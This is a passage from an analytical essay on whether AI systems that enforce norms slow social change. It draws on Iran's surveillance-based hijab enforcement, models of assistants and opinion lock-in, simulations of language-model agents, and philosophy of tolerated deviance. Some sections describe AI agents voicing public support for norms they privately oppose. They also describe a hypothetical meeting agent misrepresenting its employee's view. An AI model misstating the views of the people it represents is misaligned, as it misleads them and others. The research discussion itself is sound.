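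In April 2023, police announced a plan to use surveillance cameras and facial recognition against unveiled women. A day later, they reported sealing 137 shops and 18 restaurants and reception halls within 24 hours, according to the news site Minval.az (2023).

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) gives the fullest account of the technology. In April 2024, police launched a nationwide campaign called the Noor plan, and the state used drones to watch for uncovered women in Tehran and the south. The mission received reports of new facial recognition software installed at the gate of Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran to check on women students. A human rights organisation counted at least 618 arrests of women under the Noor plan that year.

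The investigators also obtained a copy of Nazer, a mobile app for reporting women in cars. Police officers and state-vetted members of the public enter the place, time and licence plate. The app flags the car to the police and immediately texts the registered owner a warning that police will impound the car if she ignores it. In September 2024, an update extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport. A person still has to notice the woman and decide to report her, so the app mainly automates what happens next. It corresponds to the second row of the table, but with many more people looking for violations.

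In December 2024, Iran's Supreme National Security Council suspended a law with much harsher penalties, a day after it was due to take effect, but the older rules stayed in force. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) records that officials claimed to have issued more than 97,500 public warnings during the 2025 New Year holiday. Women in three provinces kept receiving warnings by text. In October 2025, an official in Tehran announced 80,000 trained volunteers to monitor dress in public.

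Compliance with the rule fell anyway. By September 2026, women in Tehran sat in outdoor cafes without headscarves and in crop tops, according to The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026). One student who had given up the headscarf but still covered most of her arms and legs told the reporter, "I feel like I am wearing too much." In Exame's *A revolução silenciosa nas ruas de Teerã* (2026), a 57-year-old jeweller says she goes without a headscarf because she sees other women without one, but puts it back on in official or heavily patrolled areas. Her behaviour depends on both what other women do and the chance of punishment, much as Granovetter's model assumes.

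Pressure moved from women to the people who serve or employ them. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Iran's New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (2025) lists at least 50 businesses that the authorities closed between late June and early October 2025 for serving unveiled women. Eleven were in Borujerd and at least ten in Kashan, but only five were in Tehran, a far larger city. A Tehran cafe owner told the news agency AFP that she had paid fines and bribes and that the authorities had shut her cafe several times (NDTV, April 2026).

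The authorities continued to close businesses, including at least seven cafes and restaurants in Tehran on a single day in July, according to *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026). Supporters of the dress code have since run online campaigns for a boycott of businesses whose female owners don't follow it, and some women say that banks and clinics have turned them away, according to the Brazilian news site Último Segundo. The same Último Segundo article points out that a bank clerk, an employer or a customer could end up enforcing the code with no police officer present. A cafe owner who asks a customer to cover her hair may oppose the rule as much as the customer does. This resembles the false enforcement in Willer's experiments, except that the owner is protecting her livelihood instead of trying to look sincere.

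The Iranian state had cameras, an app and automatic warnings and still failed to keep a rule in place. But several other things happened at the same time, so this case isn't enough to conclude that automated enforcement doesn't work.

The protests had begun and many women had stopped wearing the headscarf before police announced the camera plan, seven months after Amini's death. A sanction protects a norm best when few people deviate from it, and in Tehran many already did. The outcome might have been different if the app had existed when a few women were starting to push their scarves back.

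Iran's leaders also chose not to use their full power. After the 2022 protests, the authorities eased enforcement to keep the peace, though they tightened it again during the Noor plan. War with Israel in June 2025, and with Israel and the United States from February 2026, gave them other priorities. In September 2026, Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, a politician and the supreme leader's father-in-law, said that wartime conditions prevented the state from acting on headscarves as it should. The state was still capable of violence. Officials acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths in the unrest of January 2026, and one human rights organisation put the number above 7,000. So the relaxation on dress looks like a choice about which conflicts to pursue. Amnesty International credits much of that choice to women's widespread resistance. If so, the official retreat was partly a result of open violation and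 not a separate cause.

A dress code backed by police is also different from a social norm. A woman who covered her hair only because she feared arrest was obeying the law, and she could stop as soon as the risk fell, without changing her view of what her neighbours expected. For other women, those expectations matter. A woman in Isfahan told AFP that religious people in some neighbourhoods still warn and harass women, and that "it's not just about the morality police". A student in Mashhad, which has one of the holiest Shia shrines, said that her city had changed less than Tehran. The law is the same in all three cities, so local norms and policing may each explain part of the gap. Most of the closures in 2025 took place outside Tehran, which suggests that policing may have differed between cities.

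In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a law far from common practice fails because few people will report violations. The app may also help Iran avoid this problem, since the state doesn't need ordinary drivers to report one another if it can recruit enough committed supporters and give each of them a phone. Researchers could learn more by asking women who received a warning, and similar women who did not, how they dressed a month later and how many others they thought had received one.

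Even a good answer would apply only to systems that punish a breach without hiding it. When a woman in Tehran gets a text warning her about her uncovered hair, people on the street have already seen her. They learn that another woman is going without a headscarf, and most of them never learn that she was warned. If a filter hid messages about pay, colleagues would never see the messages.

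## Models and first evidence on whether AI slows norm change

Researchers have so far relied on mathematical models, simulated groups, chat logs and short experiments with volunteers, rather than following a norm for years in groups with and without AI enforcement. They have also mostly studied assistants that advise people, not systems that hide, report or punish what people do.

### A model of people and their assistants

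In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind imagine a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They assume that each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and updates the record as she uses the assistant. The record is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant's advice pulls her back towards views she used to hold.

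In their model, V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. Each is a list of 60 numbers in the main simulations, but one number is enough to show how the model works. Suppose that number measures how openly an employee thinks people should talk about pay, from 0 for complete secrecy to 100 for complete openness. E might rise as jobs become easier to compare and secrecy becomes less useful to her.

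At every step, the assistant updates its record:

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate. If λ is 0.1, the record moves a tenth of the way towards the user's current values. Her own values change too:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The first part is the assistant's pull, with strength α. The second is what she learns from her own experience, at rate w. The full model adds small random changes and a pull towards the average values of the people she knows.

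Suppose E rises by 0.1 points per step. V and M eventually rise at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind E. With the default values (α and λ are both 0.1, and w is 0.05), the record rises by 0.1 points per step only when it is 1 point behind the user. At that distance, the assistant pulls her back by 0.1 points per step. To still move forward by 0.1 points, she has to learn 0.2 points per step from experience, which happens only when she is 4 points behind E. Without the assistant, she would be 2 points behind.

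The general formula is

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) × drift speed

where the drift speed is how far E moves per step. With the default values, the lag is 40 times the drift per step, compared with 20 times without AI influence. An assistant that learns slowly holds its user back much more. If λ were 0.01, the lag would be 220 times the drift.

In this basic version, the user reaches each new value 20 steps later than she would without the assistant, but she eventually changes as fast as E does. A step has no fixed length, so the extra delay could be 20 days or 20 years. The default values are also assumptions, so the doubling of the lag is an illustration, not an estimate for any real assistant.

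The user may not notice that she is behind. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, even if both are out of date, and they call the result a trust trap. In the pay example, the record is only 1 point from her values, so their formula implies that she relies on the assistant 99.8 percent of the time.

The researchers also simulated a large, sudden shift in E, once with α at 0.1 and once with α at 0.5. The population recovered quickly when α was 0.1. When α was 0.5, it was still far from the new E when the simulation ended, 120 steps after the shift, and the researchers describe it as trapped. But they prove in an appendix that such a gap always closes eventually. According to the two equations above, a user without an assistant closes nine tenths of the gap in about 45 steps. With the default λ and w, a user with one takes about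 97 steps if α is 0.1 and about 286 if α is 0.5.

### Slower institutions and fixed values

In another version of the model, E partly depends on what people think, because institutions respond to public opinion. An outside force, such as new technology, pushes E forward, while institutions pull it towards the population's average values at rate κ. People lag behind E, so they hold it back. Assistants make them lag further, and institutions then slow down along with the users. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. The speed of change settles at

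speed of outside push / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

If κ is 0.05 and the other values are the defaults, E moves at half the speed of the outside push when there is no AI influence, and at a third of the push's speed when there is. In this case the assistants reduce the speed of change by a third, rather than only delaying it.

This result requires that the public always lags behind institutions. In this version, institutions change more slowly the more closely they listen to the public, even if nobody has an AI assistant. That might describe a society adjusting to a new technology, but it fits poorly when a norm falls because ordinary people break it, since the public then changes first and institutions follow.

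An assistant can also affect what its user learns about the world. If half of that information comes through the assistant, skewed towards her old values, the lag rises from 40 to 90 times the drift per step. This is the closest the model comes to software that filters what people see, although a workplace filter would hide other people's breaches rather than reflect the user's own past.

Another appendix models values that the developer chooses, representing a document such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec as a fixed point C. The assistant's record moves partly towards the user's values and partly towards C. If both pulls are 0.1 and the other parameters are at their defaults, the user settles halfway between C and the values that would serve her best, and stays there while conditions remain the same.

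The researchers apply this to two communities with opposite needs, at +1 and −1, and a developer with values at 0. With the numbers above, the communities would settle at +0.5 and −0.5 even if their members never met. An assistant could therefore make communities more alike without anyone persuading anyone else.

The appendix keeps E fixed, but the equations also cover a moving E. If E keeps moving away from C and nobody updates C, the user follows at only half the speed of E. This case is closer than the main result to the worry about norm-enforcing AI, because the assistant holds the user to an outside standard. But if C were ahead of most users, it would pull them forward. For example, a chatbot whose developer favoured openness about pay might speed the decline of pay secrecy.

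### Inertia without sanctions

The model has no punishment, norm entrepreneurs or thresholds. Users do worse when their values are far from E, but that loss doesn't affect what they do next. Tomašev and colleagues prove that when everyone faces the same E, social influence has no effect on the population's average values, because every pull is matched by an equal pull in the opposite direction. An engineer who posted her salary in this model would move her colleagues slightly towards her, and they would move her slightly back, but she couldn't start a cascade.

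Users also respond to one another's true values, so nobody can hide a dislike of pay secrecy, and pluralistic ignorance can't arise.

The assistant pulls users towards their own past views. If an employee has always thought that people should talk about pay, an assistant with a record of that view would help her resist colleagues who wanted her to keep quiet. A system that enforced the office's norm would push her to conform. The model therefore supports a worry about inertia, in which people update their values late, but gives little support to the claim that AI suppresses deviance.

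The researchers also prove that total error rises with α, so any amount of this influence increases it. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the assistant has information only about what its user used to value, and none about the world that she doesn't already have. A real assistant might tell her that her state had banned pay secrecy, which would bring her closer to E.

The assumption that E is worth following matters too. The researchers acknowledge that a society can drift towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, and that an assistant that held people to their earlier values might then protect them. They suggest that assistants could hold users to those values less strongly when users need to adapt, but a developer would first have to know how users ought to change.

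Most of the experiments that the paper cites as evidence of AI influence don't involve a pull towards the past. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In both experiments, the AI moved people away from their earlier beliefs, so the results are better evidence for the appendix on developers' values than for the main model.

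*Tailored to you* (2026) is more relevant to personal assistants because it followed people who used personalised chatbots over time. By the end, people whose chatbots had memory were slightly less likely than a control group to think it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots, a difference of just under a quarter of a standard deviation. Personalisation had no clear effect on whether people thought it acceptable to share intimate information with an AI. These are small changes in opinions about chatbots, and they don't show that people held on to their old values.

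### Opinions that return as evidence

Most chatbots learn from many users at once, which creates another way for beliefs to become entrenched. A chatbot may repeat a group's opinions back to its members, who mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief.

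Suppose 100 employees are each estimating how many colleagues would mind people discussing pay. Every day, each employee picks up some new evidence and tells the office chatbot her current estimate. The chatbot combines the estimates and gives everyone the result. Each employee treats the result as new information, although it partly reflects what she told the chatbot the day before. When she updates her estimate and reports it, the chatbot counts the same evidence again.

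Let a be the weight that the chatbot gives to each employee's estimate, and h the weight that each employee gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means taking an estimate to be as reliable as its source claims, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as reliable. Each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by

number of people × a × h

If the multiplier is less than 1, repeated evidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, old evidence gains weight too fast for new evidence to catch up. With 100 people, the multiplier is 1 when both weights are 0.1. If both weights are 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and after 20 round trips the first day's evidence counts about 45 times as much as it did at first. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the multiplier at 1.1, and the group settled on a false value in every one.

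A false value in this sense can be very close to the truth. The model assumes that each person's evidence is unbiased and that people's errors are independent. If a typical observation is wrong by 20 percentage points, the average of 100 is wrong by about 2. A group that locked in its first day's average would be overconfident but not badly mistaken.

Pluralistic ignorance breaks this assumption and makes the loop more dangerous. Where nobody talks about pay, all 100 employees see the same silence and may all overestimate support for it. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If a few people later began to talk, their colleagues would get better evidence, but the old evidence might already carry too much weight for the new evidence to matter.

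The condition for lock-in is also harder to meet than it looks. With a million users, the formula requires only tiny weights, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight as the group grows. In their example, a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. People can also check facts for themselves.

### Simulated opinions and real chat logs

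Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, all running on GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave the agents opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, on topics including falling populations and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, the agents consulted an authority they believed to be an expert. The authority was the same model, and it had formed its view by reading the agents' opinions.

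On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. Their opinions about Ginsburg averaged about 0.5 at first, on a scale from 0 to 1, and clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Eight runs gave similar results. But the agents received no new evidence from outside, and their instructions told them how far to trust the authority, so it isn't surprising that they converged.

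Lock-in also differs from slow change, since the average opinion in the Ginsburg run moved a long way before it settled. A loop of this kind could quickly replace an existing norm and then make the new one hard to change.

For evidence from real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT's models through a free website. They analyzed about 838,000 conversations spanning a year. A language model extracted more than five million concepts from them, and the researchers arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted users' messages as diverse if two randomly chosen concepts usually lay far apart. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

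In the first test, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. If talking to a chatbot generally narrowed people's concerns, diversity should have fallen in both.

They then looked at when the website switched to a new version of a model, since a newer version had probably been trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, some of their other measures were less clear, and one showed the opposite.

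A third analysis followed the most active one percent of users and adjusted for language, time and habits of use. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. On those two, each update was associated with a small drop of about 0.14 standard deviations (calculated from the regression results, relative to the variation the model left unexplained). The drop on the main measure was also small, at about 0.12 standard deviations, and just missed significance (p = 0.07).

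The drops are also hard to connect with norms. An employee could ask a chatbot about pay in January, change her mind completely, and ask again in June, and the tree would record the same concept both times. Conversely, people may ask about fewer subjects after an update because the new version is especially good at certain tasks. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They propose a better test, in which a browser extension would alter a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.

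### Pluralistic ignorance among AI agents

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) builds a gap between private opinions and public statements into a simulation to test whether groups of AI agents would keep up a norm that most of them opposed. Neither of the previous two studies includes this gap.

YS used 100 scenarios written with the help of a language model, on subjects such as returning to the office, tipping and campus drinking. Each scenario had 20 agents, with 16 instructed to oppose the norm privately and 4 to support it. The agents were first asked in private what they really thought. They then held two rounds of group discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. A norm entrepreneur then admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them, and two more rounds followed.

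YS counted a dissenting agent as conforming if its public statements were supportive or neutral. A scenario counted as a cascade if open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after the norm entrepreneur spoke. YS ran all 100 scenarios on each of eight models.

| Model | Public conformity | Conformity without the two prompts | Scenarios with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
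| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

Between 64 and 94 percent of the dissenting agents conformed in public. Cascades followed in 0 to 26 percent of scenarios for seven of the models, and in 48 percent for GPT-4o. The agents conformed most in scenarios about personal relationships and work, and least in those about politics. It made little difference whether the norm came from a chief executive or from a few people who had mentioned it casually.

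The agents may have conformed because they were following instructions. The dissenters' prompt stated that other people seemed to support the norm and gave them the goal of fitting in. YS repeated the test without these two parts of the prompt (third column of the table). Conformity among the Llama agents fell from 92 to 52 percent, so most of their conformity above 50 percent came from those parts. The Kimi agents hardly changed, and the DeepSeek agents conformed more. YS's conclusion that conformity emerges from the interaction itself is too strong, because the remaining instructions still described each agent's opinion as a private belief, which may have suggested keeping quiet about it.

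The scoring was also crude. A program searched statements for words such as "concerns" and "reasonable", and counted any statement without a listed word as neutral, and so as conforming. YS checked the program against human judgements on 100 scenarios, and the two agreed 82 percent of the time. Conformity was 70 percent by the human judgements and 58 percent by the program's, so the program probably understated it. But YS ran this check only on GPT-4o-mini, the least conformist of the eight models.

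Some agents underestimated how much of their group opposed the norm. In private, after the discussion, the Kimi agents guessed on average that 42 percent of the group opposed it, when the true figure was 80 percent. Telling agents the true figure did not reliably make cascades more common. When the norm entrepreneur announced that an anonymous poll had found 80 percent opposition, cascades rose from 9 to 36 percent among the Llama agents but fell from 48 to 25 percent among the GPT-4o agents. A vaguer remark, that several people had privately shared the same concerns, led to more cascades than the poll did for both models. The Kimi agents never cascaded.

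The Saudi husbands in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues responded to accurate figures much more consistently than these agents did, and real societies have had cascades that none of the agents would have joined. YS reasonably concludes that simulations with language models may make norms look more stable than they are. A researcher who used such agents to test whether a chat filter slowed norm change could therefore find a long delay mostly because the agents rarely disagree.

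Other AI agents have been easier to influence. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews work by Ashery and colleagues, who found that AI agents can form shared conventions and that minorities can influence them, much as in Centola's face-naming experiment with people. Such conventions give an agent no reason to hide its views, which may explain the difference.

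The conformity of AI agents would matter more directly if they took part in human groups. Suppose a firm let agents attend meetings for absent employees. An agent that knew its employee disliked pay secrecy might still say something polite and neutral, and everyone present would think one more person was content with the rule.

### How AI could speed change

An AI that can make an existing norm look popular can also make a new one look popular. Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, tested whether people would take a group of chatbots as a guide to what is normal. They asked 29 people how much of their payment for taking part, up to $5, they would give to a children's charity. Each person then discussed donating with five AI agents that spoke in favour of it, and could change the amount afterwards. Some participants talked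 to agents similar to them in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, while the others talked to agents with different identities.

People who talked to similar agents raised their average donation from $0.23 to $1.04. Those who talked to different agents raised theirs from $0.16 to $0.38, a change that was not quite statistically significant. The first group also felt more strongly that donating was common (an empirical expectation) and that others thought they should do it (a normative expectation). Referring to the chatbots, one participant explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

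This was a single-session pilot study. Every participant talked to agents, so some might have given more simply because the researchers asked them twice. The researchers also excluded five people who failed attention checks. The reported percentages imply that four of them came from the group with similar agents, which could have distorted the comparison.

If the effect is real, five agents discussing their salaries might make talk about pay seem normal to an employee who had never heard a colleague mention it. Five agents praising discretion could have the opposite effect. Neither conversation would be evidence of what her colleagues think, so their reaction might unpleasantly surprise her if she acted on the impression she got from the agents.

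People also don't always treat machines as they treat one another. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots were better than humans at getting a partner to cooperate, until the partner learned they were bots. An AI trendsetter may likewise have less influence once people know it is an AI. A chatbot has no job to lose, so employees would learn much less from seeing it disclose a salary without being punished than from seeing a colleague do so.

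An AI can also change what people personally think is right. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a study of 53 people, 47 of whom took part in a follow-up. Participants rated how immoral various acts were and discussed them with a chatbot instructed to argue for leniency if they had first judged an act harshly and for strictness if they had judged it mildly. People who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one the next time anyway, which can look like persuasion. For comparison, participants also discussed non-moral subjects with a neutral chatbot. A person whose moral judgement changes may still not behave differently if she expects other people to disapprove.

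Correcting her beliefs about those other people might do more. Costello's results suggest that people will often accept a correction from an AI, even on a subject they care about. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes further experiments on these dialogues. One compares them with a conversation about an unrelated topic. In another, participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds. This second experiment matters for norms because employees might distrust their employer's chatbot if they thought the employer stood to gain.

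But a conspiracy theory is easier to correct than a mistaken belief about what colleagues think, because a chatbot can draw on published evidence, such as the evidence for the moon landings. No one has published what 100 employees privately think about pay secrecy, so someone would first have to ask them, as Bursztyn and colleagues asked the men in Riyadh. A chatbot that guessed instead could repeat the mistake that keeps the employees silent.

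AI might also help people who already want to break a norm. An employee may hesitate to ask her manager whether she can post her salary, because asking would reveal her plan. A chatbot could privately explain her legal rights, help her word the message and suggest that she first approach a colleague she trusts. The closest evidence is the experiment by Underhill and colleagues, in which learning about the law made workers more willing to ask about pay, though it may have changed only their intentions.

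Even a small effect on behaviour could matter. In the earlier model of a ten-person office, private advice that raised each person's rate of deviance from 5 to 6 percent would cut the average wait for change from about 970 periods to about 490. Advice that informed employees without making them deviate more often would not shorten the wait.

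## Which deviance deserves room

A shorter wait for change is good only if the new norm is better than the old one. According to premise 4, some of the change lost to AI enforcement would have been moral improvement. This is almost certainly true over a long enough period, since societies have dropped many norms that hardly anyone would now defend. But this doesn't show that groups should tolerate more deviance, because tolerance also protects people who hurt others or weaken good norms.

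### Mill's experiments of living

The classic case for letting people break with custom is in the third chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought people are as fallible about how to live as about what to believe. They can test an opinion by debating it, but somebody has to live a way of life before others can see how it turns out. He therefore wanted society to permit different "experiments of living", as long as they did not injure others.

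Mill treated custom as evidence of what earlier people had learned from experience. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or their conclusion may not suit someone in unusual circumstances. For example, people in an office might have stopped discussing pay after a few comparisons caused resentment. If nobody there has compared salaries since, the staff don't know whether doing so would still cause resentment.

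Mill conceded that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others copied them. He still wanted wide freedom, partly because he thought original people could develop only where everyone had it, and partly because he thought making choices is good for a person even if nobody else learns from them.

Mill's historical evidence is poor. He credited Europe's progress to the variety of its peoples and ways of life, and contrasted it with China, which he wrongly believed had stood still for thousands of years. Even an accurate comparison of two civilisations couldn't isolate the effect of tolerating eccentrics.

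Mill described a kind of conformity that forbids people to be different but allows change "provided all change together", as with yearly fashions in dress. So a society with very little deviance could still change its norms often, but no one would have tried the alternatives first. A company might cause this kind of change by altering the advice of one chatbot that millions of people use.

### Anderson on contesting a rule

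Mill's experimenters mostly keep to their own affairs, while the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more interested in people who disrupt a rule that others have imposed on them. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes moral rules as terms that everyone living under them could accept. We can't discover such terms just by thinking hard, because what people can accept is partly a question of fact.

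Powerful people are especially likely to get this wrong, since they can impose rules that suit them. Anderson's example of bias is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed both slavery and the subjection of women. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but he was willing to keep many people enslaved for decades so that their owners would not be ruined.

Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention, in which people complain about a rule, demand changes and interfere with its normal operation. Contention can supply evidence as well as pressure. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south to be enslaved, which was evidence against the claim by slavery's defenders that enslaved people were better off than Northern wage workers. Enslaved people also broke tools and left plantations without permission, which showed that they did not accept the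 regime.

Contention can also make a rule too burdensome to keep. Anderson says that supporters of segregation in the American South would have been willing to talk forever without changing anything, so the civil rights movement turned to boycotts, strikes and blocked streets. Television showed the violence of the response, and embarrassed northern businesses pressed the southern branches of department stores to desegregate. In this case, punishing deviance in public helped to bring down the norm, but when a filter quietly hides a message, onlookers don't see the punishment.

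It is hard to call a change progress without assuming the new norm is better. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests looking at how the change came about. If it resulted from experiments in living, or from a process that reduced people's biases, that is a reason to think it an improvement. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, applies this idea to societies such as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery. They experimented with different arrangements for free labour, and freed people contested the terms, which helped shape what these societies took freedom to mean.

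This account fits abolition well, but it doesn't explain all moral progress. Animals and small children cannot organise a boycott, yet many countries have passed laws to protect them because other people argued for those laws.

### Why a useful breach is hard to recognise

Mill thought most people could not tell which breaches would lead to better norms, because a practice whose benefits everyone could already see would not be original. If he is right, most people cannot tolerate only those breaches and punish the rest.

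People also judge a breach by standards they learned under the existing norm. Philosophers often test a moral view by adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until the two are consistent. Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, warns that where an ideology prevails, this method risks favouring the status quo. She thinks people can reach a better standpoint through consciousness raising, which changes how they understand their social world. She adds that not everything that looks like consciousness raising is warranted. Someone who joins a racist movement, for example, may also feel that he now understands society better.

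Opponents can make a useful breach even harder to recognise. The philosopher Briana Toole, in *Resisting from the Margins* (2026), describes how they misrepresent an act of resistance to the public or accuse the people resisting of breaking the "rules of resistance". When an engineer posts her salary in the team's chat, for instance, her manager might call it a violation of privacy, or say she should have gone to the personnel department first.

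Open conflict doesn't always clarify a moral question, at least for a while. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie 2015) describes how, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, some Protestants attacked slavery ever more forcefully while others defended it ever more idealistically. Until then, slavery had generally been seen as a tolerable evil. An observer partway through this dispute could reasonably have concluded that antislavery activists were making things worse.

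The engineer's colleagues face a smaller version of this problem. On the day she posts her salary, they can see that she has broken a norm and that some people are uncomfortable, but they can't yet tell whether her message will lead to fairer pay, lasting resentment or nothing.

### Most deviance reforms nothing

A person who jumps a queue or steals a colleague's lunch is not trying out a better rule. Even resistance to a terrible norm usually leaves it in place. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown points out that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and enslaved people attacked it from time to time, but no lasting and successful moral campaign against it arose until that of the British abolitionists in the 1700s. The resistance that Anderson describes may have been necessary for abolition, but for most of history it was not enough.

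Tolerance can also weaken norms that protect people. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, studied how quickly the norm against expressing xenophobic views can weaken. In 2018, they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area and offered each an extra dollar for authorising a donation to a group that campaigns against immigration. The donation cost the participants nothing. Participants read a quotation from the group's founder, who wanted the United States to keep a clear "European-American majority".

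Before making the offer, the researchers told half the participants that Donald Trump had won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area in 2016, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county. Both statements were true. The researchers also promised half the participants anonymity and gave the others reason to think people from their area would see their choice. The table shows how many authorised the donation.

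| Information about the election | Anonymous choice | Apparently public choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump barely changed what people did anonymously, but it removed their reluctance to do the same thing in public. It also raised their average estimate of the share of local voters who agreed with the founder's statement from 43 to 50 percent.

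In a second experiment, about 1,800 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had authorised the donation. They gave an average of $0.88 if they thought the donor had acted publicly in an area Trump won, compared with $0.78 to $0.81 in the other conditions. 8 percent gave such a donor nothing, compared with 18 to 22 percent otherwise. They may have suspected that the donor was going along with the neighbours. So when a view seems popular, people who dislike it may punish others less for expressing it.

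These were single decisions made online, and some donors may have wanted less immigration without feeling hostile to immigrants. The first experiment also can't show whether the news about Trump reduced the stigma or the news about Clinton created it, although an earlier experiment around the 2016 election suggests Trump's rise reduced it. Bursztyn and colleagues found no change in private views, but they think hearing such opinions more often could eventually change them.

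The Saudi husbands also changed their behaviour because they learned that a view was more popular than they had thought. Most people who support women's freedom to work will approve of the change in Riyadh and worry about the one in Pittsburgh. Anderson's test doesn't easily separate the two, since neither group learned anything new about the women or immigrants affected. Calling the first change an improvement and the second a loss also requires a view about what women and immigrants are owed.

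### Does disorder spread?

Tolerating a harmless breach might also encourage people to break other, more valuable norms. Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg tested this in the Dutch city of Groningen for *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008). They attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33 percent of cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground or hung it on another bicycle, compared with 69 percent when the walls had graffiti. In another experiment, they left an envelope visibly containing a five-euro note sticking out of a mailbox. Thirteen percent of passers-by took it when the area was tidy, 27 percent when graffiti covered the mailbox and 25 percent when litter lay around it.

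Later work supports a weaker effect. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker (2014) criticised the design and statistics of these experiments, including the lack of safeguards against observer bias. Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring (2015) ran three field experiments and also found that breaches of one norm led people to break that norm and others, but only when little was at stake. If that holds in an office, people who see a colleague ignore the rule on discussing pay may become more careless about the dress code, but they are unlikely to start falsifying expenses.

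The loss of a moral norm may be harder to repair than a defaced wall. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when life is fairly secure. They become less inclusive when they see outsiders as a threat, such as carriers of disease or rivals for scarce resources. The threat need not be real, so a demagogue can cause moral regress by persuading people that a minority endangers them.

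On this view, a norm against demeaning minorities most needs protection when people are frightened, which is also when they are likely to listen to someone who breaches it. An AI system that kept enforcing the norm during a panic might do some good. But Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people stop condemning things that were never wrong, such as premarital sex. Talking about one's pay could be another example. A system that resisted all change would also delay this kind of progress.

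### Who benefits from tolerance

In practice, people seldom tolerate deviance according to its merits. Mill observed that people needed a title or some other badge of rank to do as they liked without losing others' good opinion, and that society judged unconventional women more harshly than unconventional men. Even rank gave limited protection, and he complained that courts treated small oddities in people's daily lives as proof of insanity and took away control of their property.

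Police discretion can follow a similar pattern. The American Civil Liberties Union (2020) found that Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana in 2018, although the two groups used it at similar rates. The lax enforcement that helped make marijuana acceptable therefore benefited white users much more.

Automatic enforcement may treat people more equally than police officers do. Wenfei Xu and colleagues (2024) compared police stops and speed camera tickets in Chicago with the racial make-up of drivers on the same roads. Where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54 percent of camera tickets and about 70 percent of police stops. Police stop people for many reasons besides speeding, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough to take this possibility seriously.

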